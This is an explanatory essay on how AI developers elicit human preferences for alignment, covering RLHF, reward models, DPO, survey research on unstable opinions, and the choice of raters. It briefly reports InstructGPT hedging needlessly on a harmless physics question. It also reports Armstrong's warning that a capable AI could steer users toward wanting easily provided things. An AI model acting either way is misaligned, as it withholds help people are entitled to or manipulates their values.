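# Preference elicitation for AI alignment: how question framing, group identity and disagreement change the answers

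## How AI developers learn values by asking people

Preference elicitation is any procedure that asks people to rate, rank, choose or explain in order to learn what they prefer or value. Companies that build AI systems use it for alignment, the work of making a system behave in line with human preferences and values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out as predictors of text. Given a quiz question, such a model may well produce another quiz question because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, quiz questions usually come in lists in the text it learned from. Developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant, and for that they need some measure of which answers are better. For much of what a chatbot does, nobody knows how to write that measure as a rule, so developers ask people. The people who answer are called respondents, whether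 they are members of the public filling in a survey or paid contractors rating chatbot answers.

There are three common ways to ask people about their values. One is the opinion survey, which presents people with general questions or statements. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, had 1,000 demographically representative Americans rank statements about what matters in making AI safe for the public, and add their own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had agreed to consider and respond to the results, according to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*.

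A developer can also describe hypothetical cases and ask people to choose what should happen. In a typical case, the brakes of a driverless car fail, and the respondent decides whether it should stay on course and hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. Researchers can vary who is in the car and who is on the road to estimate how much each detail affects people's choices.

The remaining form shows respondents what a model has written and asks them to rate it or compare it with something else. This form feeds training most directly. Its results can also differ from a survey's. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked the same people both kinds of question for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The qualities that respondents called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for favouring a particular answer.

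### From one comparison to a trained model

AI developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape a model's behaviour with people's answers. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. It trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these examples, and the contractors then compared the model's answers.

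In a single comparison, a respondent reads a user's request and two outputs, then picks the one they prefer. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which is quicker than comparing them two at a time because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The record for each pair contains the request, the two outputs and the respondent's choice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a pairwise comparison omits the respondent's reason and the strength of the preference, and gives the respondent no way to separate personal taste from a view of the public good.

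OpenAI then fitted a reward model to many thousands of such records. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to predict how highly people would rate an output. OpenAI made its own from a language model by removing the final layer, which produces words, and training what remained to produce a single number, the score. To connect scores with picks, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. With rA and rB as the scores of the two outputs, and in the logistic form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives, it reads:

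P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of picking A is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Solving the formula for the score difference gives rA − rB = ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. If 75% of picks go to A, the odds are three to one and the score difference is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Fitting works by correcting the reward model's predictions. Suppose that halfway through training it scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The formula then predicts a 43% chance that the respondent picks A. The respondent did pick A, so training raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the remaining 57%. If A had already been two points ahead, the prediction would have been 88% and the adjustment much smaller. Because one network scores every text, each correction also shifts the scores of similar answers, which lets the reward model score answers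 that no respondent has seen.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same request are meaningful. Adding ten points to the score of every answer leaves the predicted choices unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, reports that a reward model gave negative scores to both the chosen and the rejected answers in a well-known set of comparisons, though the chosen answers scored higher on average.

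In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without any further labels from respondents. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalized the language model for drifting from its starting version, since a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

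The procedure worked by the contractors' own judgment. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices had not been used to train them, the models predicted 69.6% of those contractors' choices, a little below the rate of about 73% at which contractors agreed with one another.

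The same process also passes on anything else that influenced the contractors' choices. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Its developers suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, which may have led the contractors to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn the same preference. They also acknowledged that the preferences they had captured were mostly their contractors' and their own.

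Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO skips the separate reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. Training makes the picked answer more likely, and the other less likely, relative to the starting model. The score of an answer is β·log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps p close to p₀. The full derivation has another term that takes a great deal of compute to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. DPO needs less compute than RLHF and is simpler to run, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula and interprets the same picks in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement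 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, when people's answers are pooled, DPO changes how developers represent the reward but does not help them decide whose preferences should count.

### Where human judgments enter in 2026

RLHF used to be nearly all of this later training and is now one part of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) places it between an earlier stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and a newer one that uses verifiable rewards. In the newer stage, a program scores the model's output, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls training with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and cites DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason step by step without any human preference data.

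Developers still use human preferences where a program can't check the answer. Lambert mentions style and other subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it, so it is hard to tell how much any one company relies on human preferences.

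According to *What Broke & Why*, a small network trained to predict human preferences judges answers in preference tuning more often than a person does. The *Rufus-Air* recipe includes an RLHF stage for which its developers collected no new human judgments. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and used an openly available reward model for all the scoring. Flaws in the human answers used to train a reward model can therefore affect a language model whose developers never questioned anyone.

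Developers can also use people's answers to shape written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four outputs for each prompt they reviewed. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI revised some passages of the Spec where they differed. The company acknowledged that participants had judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

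In the same study, respondents rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could write their own, which helps show the reasons behind their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to score new outputs. The higher-scoring output matched an individual respondent's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the criteria only partly explain people's choices.

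### What a 75% share can mean

Suppose 100 respondents each compare A with B once, and 75 pick A. A reward model that exactly fits this share scores A 1.10 points above B. Quite different groups of people could have produced the same 75% share.

If 75 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, the split could have several explanations. Each person may lean towards A and, if asked repeatedly, would pick it three times out of four. Or the group may be divided, with 75 people who always prefer A and 25 who always prefer B. Or the question's wording may have produced the majority. In that case, 25 people firmly prefer A, 25 firmly prefer B, and the other 50 have no opinion. When asked which answer is "more balanced", those 50 all choose A because it opens with a promise to present both sides.

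All of these groups get the same score, but a second round of reworded questions would show the differences between them. The table is based on the assumptions that wording sways only people without an opinion, and that the new wording pulls them towards B as strongly as the old wording pulled them towards A.

| Group | First picks for A | Expected share repeating their pick, same wording | Expected picks for A, wording that favours B | Score difference after rewording |
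|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 75 | 62.5% | 75 | +1.10 |
| Firmly divided | 75 | 100% | 75 | +1.10 |
| Half follow the wording | 75 | 100% | 25 | −1.10 |

Repeating a question identifies people whose answers waver, but only rewording it identifies people whose answers depend on the wording, because they answer the same way each time the wording is the same. Training data seldom allow either check. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons, so for most pairs they could not observe what share of contractors, such as 75%, preferred one response. A reward model has to infer such shares from choices on similar pairs.

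Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, and that training on it is defensible. But if the wording of the question produced the result, the developer should rewrite the question.

A firmly divided group is harder to deal with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such division as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the respondent is. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The students who needed the grant lose much more than the majority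 gains. The comparisons don't record that imbalance, and fitting a score to the comparisons in effect combines the conflicting preferences by a voting rule that nobody chose.

To read a lead of 1.10 as a measure of what people want, a developer has to make three assumptions, which Ghafouri and colleagues find built into standard RLHF:

- each respondent has a preference about the outputs;
- the question captures that preference;
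- disagreement between respondents is error, which pooling many answers removes.

The 50 people without an opinion violate the first assumption, and a respondent who forms a preference only while answering fits it poorly. The "more balanced" wording violates the second assumption, and the firmly divided group violates the third. All three can hold well enough when one output is plainly better than the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons are like this. They expect trouble mainly with contested value judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

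Defenders of current practice can reply that statisticians already have models with separate parameters for each respondent or each question. Given enough answers per person, such a model could distinguish the 75 from the 25. But the 50 who have no opinion have no preference to estimate, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.

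## Deciding what the answers should measure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a business plan. In an earlier survey, this user said they wanted honest criticism from AI systems, but when offered two replies, they pick the one that praises the plan. They don't know that the praise relies on a wrong figure for local rents, and would pick the critical reply if they did. After a week's thought, they might want something else, perhaps criticism that starts with the most serious problem and leaves the small ones for later.

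A developer who wants the chatbot to respect this user's preferences could measure any of four things, and each calls for a different way of collecting answers.

| Target | What the developer collects | What this user seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| What people say | Survey answers and written instructions | Honest criticism |
| What people choose | Picks, purchases and clicks | Praise |
| What people would say if informed | Answers after the relevant facts | The reply with the correct rent |
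| What people would endorse on reflection | Answers after time to think and revise | The most serious problem first |

The argument for going by what people say is that they can use words to describe a situation they have never faced, give a reason, set a limit, or ask for help resisting a habit of their own, none of which they can do through a choice alone. Ellis and Huang point out in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) that a description can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, while a few choices are usually consistent with several different preferences.

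Choices, however, can show what people want even when they can't explain it. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf, for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. The traveller's past bookings might have shown that they avoid long layovers. When money or time is at stake, people also have a reason to choose carefully and less reason to try to make a good impression.

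People usually want a thing because of what they believe about it. If the belief is false, they may get what they asked for and find that they didn't want it. That is the argument for measuring informed answers, the ones people would give if they knew the relevant facts. Informed answers also have a practical advantage, because a developer can correct a user's false belief about rent, for example, without judging the user's values.

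Well-informed people can still have desires they don't endorse. Someone may know exactly what a cigarette does, light one, and still wish they didn't want it. People who separate their impulses from the values they stand by have reason to want an AI system to follow the values, especially if they will use it for years. A considered value is one a person would endorse after getting the relevant information and time to reflect, so it corrects for both missing information and impulse.

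The comparisons that developers use to train chatbots fall somewhere between stating a preference and making a choice. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the training methods as drawing on revealed preferences, the preferences that people's choices suggest. A contractor who picks reply A does make a choice, but doesn't have to follow the reply's advice, pay for it or live with the result, so the pick is also much like a survey answer.

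### Whether a preference exists before the question

A developer can record people's preferences only if they have them before being asked. In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse gave the best-known reason to doubt that they do. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and the role of private business in housing and electric power. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

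Smith's (1981) review *Nonattitudes* explains why Converse thought people had not simply changed their minds. The national totals had barely moved, so huge numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction and cancel out. Answers given four years apart also agreed about as well as answers given two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should add up over time.

Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with a firm, unchanging opinion and people who picked a side at random. Suppose 30 people in 100 hold a firm opinion and 70 guess. In a second interview, 35 of the guessers will repeat their answer by luck, which makes 65 repeated answers in all. The 35 people who switched sides must all be guessers, so about half of them should switch again in a third interview. The 65 who repeated their answer include 30 people with firm opinions and 35 guessers, so about 73% of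 them should give the same answer again.

Converse's prediction matched the third interview almost perfectly on the question about housing and power. It matched less closely on other questions, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. He concluded that fewer than one American in five had an opinion about housing and power. The rest had given non-attitudes, meaning that they had no opinion but answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

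Other surveys support this. Smith cites a study from the 1950s in which 62% to 83% of the people who didn't know a basic fact about an issue still offered an opinion on it. A 1978 national survey asked respondents where they stood between liberal and conservative, and 4.7% said they didn't know when interviewers didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4% when they did.

Christopher Achen reanalysed Converse's interviews in 1975 and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. People with steady opinions can find them hard to place on a vaguely worded scale, so their answers vary. Achen reasoned that if the variation came from people without opinions, it should be greater among those who know little about politics, but he found hardly any difference. Zaller (2012) reports in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that later researchers, who had better data, usually did find a difference.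 Political knowledge explained some of the randomness but not all, which suggests that Converse and Achen had each found part of the cause.

The division into firm believers and guessers also looks too sharp. Zaller tabulates the answers of 1,352 Americans asked in both 1990 and 1992 whether government should provide more or fewer services. On a seven-point scale, 22% chose the same point both times. Another 32% moved but stayed in the same part of the scale, 17% moved further, and 28% had no opinion in at least one interview. Smith had already argued that attitudes and non-attitudes form a continuum, and that Converse never made clear how empty an answer had to be to count as a non-attitude.

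In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992), Zaller and Stanley Feldman had earlier proposed that people have a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, they think of a few of these, more likely the ones they have thought about recently, and answer according to the average. This explanation requires neither random guessing nor a fixed opinion.

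Suppose, for example, that a woman holds ten considerations about a policy, six in favour and four against. If three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she will support the policy 67% of the time. If five come to mind, this rises to 74%, and if she goes through all ten, she will always support it. Now suppose the wording of the question reminds her of one consideration against, and two more come to mind at random. Her chance of supporting the policy drops from 67% to 42%, though she hasn't learned anything or changed her view of any consideration.

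A teacher in Zaller and Feldman's data behaved much like this. In May 1987 the teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention education. In the same study, interviewers asked half the respondents, just after they answered, what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. The other half had to talk about both sides before answering, and about 75% of them were ambivalent.

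The considerations people mentioned also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when people mentioned them after answering and about 0.4 when they mentioned them before. People may have been justifying an answer they had already given, which would inflate the higher figure. Zaller and Feldman say the correlations don't prove that the considerations caused the answers.

Psychologists who study decisions have taken the argument further. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes from two decades of research that people often form a preference while answering. His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also titled *The Construction of Preference*, give the example of choosing between bets and pricing them. Offered a 90% chance of winning $10 and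 a 10% chance of winning $90, many people would choose the safer bet but ask for more money to give up the riskier one. A common explanation is that people look at the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price and don't adjust enough for the odds. Since each ranking comes from a reasonable method, Slovic asks in what sense the preference exists.

People's values on complex and unfamiliar issues are labile, meaning that small changes in how someone asks can shift them. Because the asker will influence the answer in any case, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested in 1980 that it might be better to influence it openly, by helping the respondent work out a view. They warned that even great care might not remove contradictions in what a person values.

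Preferences of this kind may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision and then returned to their starting point, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the same happens when respondents compare chatbot outputs, a dataset can contain preferences that they no longer held by the end of the session.

These theories imply different ways to handle the same unstable answer. Converse would set it aside. Achen's diagnosis implies asking better questions or averaging over many of them. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged over many questions on the same subject and found that people's opinions then looked much more stable, a result Zaller accepts. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the developer would do better to collect the considerations on both sides. And if the respondent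 made up the preference on the spot, the developer needs to record how the question was asked, because the answer can't be separated from the procedure.

None of the theories applies equally to every question. Zaller and Feldman describe Converse's claim as extreme and intended only for highly abstract issues. People who care about a subject also tend to give steadier answers on it. A respondent who cooks probably has a usable preference between two recipes. They may never have thought about how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a stranger, and their choice between two answers to that question will depend more on what the question brings to mind.

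### When people say one thing and choose another

Even people with settled preferences can be poor at putting them into words. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with different prizes and odds, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted these later choices from the participant's earlier ones, and another copy predicted them from the written instructions. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

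The agent given the participant's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of later ones, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. An agent given no information about the participant predicted 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult problems. Two from easy problems gave only 68%, since nearly everyone answers easy problems the same way.

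The difficulty seems to lie in writing the description. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description predicted 73% of the participant's later choices. A written description can therefore carry almost as much information as the choices. However, Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

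Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. For example, some people choose a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under the theory, dividing both chances by the same number shouldn't change the decision. For each such pattern a participant showed, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent using instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent using choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to explain.

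Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which method worked better for them. Among those for whom the choice of agent mattered, 56% picked the better one to act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by letting people decide how to communicate.

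The experiment gives choices an advantage because it measures success by whether an agent predicts more choices of the same kind. If a participant regularly took bets they regretted, an agent that copied the habit would score well. Ellis and Huang recognise that a person's true preference may be unclear when impatience or the wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they do. Small lotteries mostly avoid this problem, but it affects many of the things people want from a chatbot.

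Training may determine whether a model favors people's instructions or their choices, even if its developers never decided between them. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both instructions and choices, and looked at the cases where the two implied different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers think the companies' training methods may explain the difference, but two models are too few to show that.

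Social media offers a larger test of what happens when a company relies on users' behaviour. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm favoured posts that users were likely to like, reply to or otherwise engage with. In February 2023, the researchers collected the posts that the algorithm ranked highest for each of about 800 users, along with the newest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

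Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological timeline. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Angry and delighted replies both count as engagement, so a system that learns from replies can't easily tell them apart.

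Milli and colleagues also reranked the posts by what users said they wanted. That reduced anger and hostility, but it also showed users fewer posts from people they disagreed with, which could reinforce echo chambers. Following stated preferences would have spared users some posts they disliked, but it might have harmed public debate in a way that no individual user had reason to consider.

In other cases behaviour is the better guide to how much an opinion matters. Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz showing that American voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues, then give those positions little weight when they vote. A survey would record a clear preference without showing how little it affects the respondent's vote.

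In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan report six online surveys with 1,928 American participants, which found a gap between what people considered moral and what they would buy. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy the car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

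Both answers in the surveys were stated preferences, not actual purchases, so they don't show a conflict between words and deeds, though people often cite them that way. One answer concerned how cars in general should behave, and the other concerned buying a car that would put the respondent's own family at risk. A person can consistently want a rule for everyone and be unwilling to follow it alone. A manufacturer who looked only at sales would learn what buyers want for themselves but not which rule they would support. It therefore matters whether a developer asks people to answer as individual users or as members of the public choosing a rule for everyone.

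Researchers can't assume that observed behaviour is the best measure of what people want. People open an app out of habit, answer a message on impulse, or use a particular chatbot because their employer pays for it. Li adds that someone may give up one value to protect another, so that a single action misrepresents both, and that people can adapt what they want to the little they can get. An employee who never asks for shorter hours may have decided long ago that asking was pointless. Developers could interpret a choice much better if they knew which options the person lacked and whether they later regretted it, but logs of behaviour rarely record either.

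### What people would want under better conditions

If both words and actions can mislead, a developer might aim at what people would want if nothing were misleading them. The philosopher Peter Railton develops this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and circumstances, and who reasoned without error, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what this ideal advisor would want for him.

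The advisor has to say what the actual person should want, given that person's limits. For example, a fully informed Lonnie would not need a guidebook himself, but he would still want the real Lonnie to carry one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. One of his motives was to leave room for moral progress. If people in an earlier century had built such an AI to serve their stated preferences, it would have preserved the cruelties they approved of.

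Developers cannot interview an ideal advisor; they can only bring respondents closer to being one, by giving them facts, time and other people's arguments, and see whether their answers change. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objects that there may be no single viewpoint that full information would lead respondents to.

Sobel argues that to compare two lives properly, an informed advisor needs to know what each is like from the inside. This isn't possible for some lives. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing how people live elsewhere, so an advisor who has that knowledge can't have the experience. If the advisor lives through the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel, and the advice could depend on the order. Erasing the advisor's memory after each life and restoring everything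 at the end doesn't help much, because it is unclear how anyone would react to so many memories at once, or why every equally informed version of the same person would react alike. If they react differently, there are several answers to what this person would want if fully informed.

Sobel's argument is most damaging to comparisons between whole lives. The user with the business plan needs one figure about rents, and knowing it doesn't prevent them from understanding anything else. A developer can settle for modest improvements of this sort and check whether people reach the same view when the facts come in a different order. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and their choice influences the result.

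Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a hidden answer to find even in everyday cases. His essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* starts from a Cold War survey that asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. Zaller and Feldman report that 37% agreed when that question came first, and 73% agreed when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia. Armstrong calls it a mistake to ask which figure shows what people really valued. He suggests that most of them believed somewhat in a free press and somewhat in national security, and that the opening question drew their attention to one of these.

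The figures suggest a narrower conclusion. If asking about American reporters first can only push people towards agreement, then about 37% would have agreed in either order, 27% would have refused in either order, and the remaining 36% would have changed their answer with the order. Armstrong's description fits that 36% well on this question. Almost two-thirds apparently had an opinion that did not depend on the order.

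Armstrong expects more trouble with questions that nobody has faced yet, where people will stretch their existing principles to fit and could do so in more than one way. He also warns that if chance experiences determine what people come to value, a sufficiently capable AI could arrange those experiences. A system rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences could do well by giving them what they want, or by steering them towards wanting things that are easy to provide.

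A reader of the essay replied that AI systems should leave people's inconsistencies alone and present the world in ways that people would approve of. The response was that choosing how to present the world already means choosing between people's values. Armstrong makes a similar point about whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values. Someone has to decide how much that behaviour counts, and that person will probably be sober when deciding. He concludes that developers can't make human values precise without making value judgments of their own. So a developer who claims to train on considered values should say what information people got, who selected it and how long they had to think. Otherwise nobody else can tell whether the process clarified people's values or changed them.

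### Whether to aim at preferences at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, however carefully a developer collects them. They call the usual approach "preferentist". Li explains that this approach assumes people's preferences express their values, so that a system following the preferences will also follow the values.

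One of their complaints is that a preference leaves out most of what a value contains. Since a comparison doesn't record reasons, a reply rejected as cruel looks the same as one rejected as dull. Li connects this with philosophers' distinction between thin concepts such as "bad", which only evaluate, and thick ones such as "cruel", which also describe what is wrong. A system trained only on thin verdicts may have trouble with a new case because it has no record of what respondents objected to.

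Another complaint is that a single score can't represent values that people can't rank. Someone choosing between a career and caring for a parent may think neither is better, without thinking they are equally good. If people split evenly between two answers, both get the same score, whether people thought them equally good or didn't know how to compare them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A good tutor, for example, explains a problem even though most students working late at night would prefer to be given the solution. Li gives an example from healthcare. Nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis, but both professions accept principles such as respect for the patient's autonomy. Averaging their preferences would blur the differences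 between the two jobs without identifying the principles they share.

The best reply is that these examples expose bad questions. Students who think a tutor should explain can say so if the developer asks which tutor they would want for a whole term instead of which reply they want tonight. A preference can be a judgment that takes everything into account, including cruelty, duty and other people's needs. An appeal to roles also requires asking people, because somebody has to put proposals to patients and nurses to find out which standards they would agree to. Their answers will be preferences about rules, and like any others, they can depend on wording and on what comes to mind.

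Li warns that negotiation places the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. The result may therefore depend on how well organised a community already is, and groups without the time or institutions to take part could end up with a system that suits them worse.

Developers will still need people's preferences, as the reply shows, but that doesn't mean they should maximise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can treat an answer as evidence, possibly weak or mistaken, about which standard people could accept. A developer could then discount a choice made by someone who had no opinion, or give weight to an objection from a minority whom a rule would harm. OpenAI used respondents' rankings in roughly this way when it revised its Model Spec, but it still had to judge which disagreements called for a change.

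## Choosing whom to ask and in what capacity

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a chatbot should tell jokes about a religion when users ask for them. The developer could ask whichever paid workers are available, a cross-section of the public, followers of the religion, or professional content moderators. These groups may well disagree. Their answers can also depend on the role the developer asks them to take, since a person who enjoys such a joke in private may not want a chatbot to tell it to everyone.

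### Who is available, typical, affected or expert

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach. Examples include the 40 or so contractors who trained InstructGPT and most groups of raters from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people sign up for short paid tasks. A convenience sample is cheap, and it works well enough when nearly everyone would agree, for example that a summary shouldn't leave out the main point. But people who sign up differ from people who don't, and collecting more answers from the same source doesn't fix that. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million ballots, mostly from people it found through lists of telephone and car owners, and predicted a win for the presidential candidate who then lost in a landslide.

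A representative sample resembles the population it comes from, ideally because researchers drew names at random. With 1,000 random respondents, the share who prefer a reply will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure. Online studies rarely draw names at random, so researchers match the sample to census figures or weight the responses afterwards. Suppose graduates make up 80% of a sample but 35% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 40% of other people prefer reply A. The raw result is 64% for A. Weighting each group by its share of the population lowers the result to 50.5%.

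The correction counts each non-graduate more than seven times as much as each graduate, so 1,000 answers are only about as precise as 440 from a simple random sample. It also assumes that non-graduates who do online tasks think like those who don't.

Even a perfect cross-section has few members of small groups. If 1% of the population follows the religion in the jokes, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten followers. A developer whose mistakes would mainly affect one group can recruit that group's members directly, and they may notice things that other people miss. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Still, the people affected by a decision often disagree with one another, and somebody has to decide who counts as affected,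 since a ban on religious jokes, for example, also affects comedians.

Experts are the right people to ask when the answer depends on knowledge, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous or whether a reply breaks an existing policy, but they have no special authority over what the public ought to tolerate. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared expert and public judgments of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Google's trust and safety experts and 104 raters from across the United States labelled each conversation.

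The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Some of this gap may come from counting by majority, because a conversation that worried 45 of the 104 raters could still count as safe. The experts also wrote rating guidelines as part of their job. A developer who replaced its own experts with a majority vote would let through many conversations that the experts wanted to stop. It would need to decide whether the experts were too strict or the majority had missed something.

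### A wider pool of raters

The PRISM dataset was the most ambitious attempt of its time to collect preferences from beyond small pools of contractors. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. After a survey, each person held about six conversations with language models on topics they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a sliding scale, recorded as 1 to 100. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

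A code links each rating to the rater's background, stated preferences and description of their own values. Researchers can therefore look up who disliked a low-scoring answer, which standard comparison data rarely allow.

In Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues used samples that Prolific had matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered this option only in those two countries and required at least 300 people per sample. The samples still deviated somewhat from recent census figures. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to give each region a similar share of participants. The quotas kept countries with many Prolific workers from dominating the sample, but they couldn't make participants representative of their own countries.

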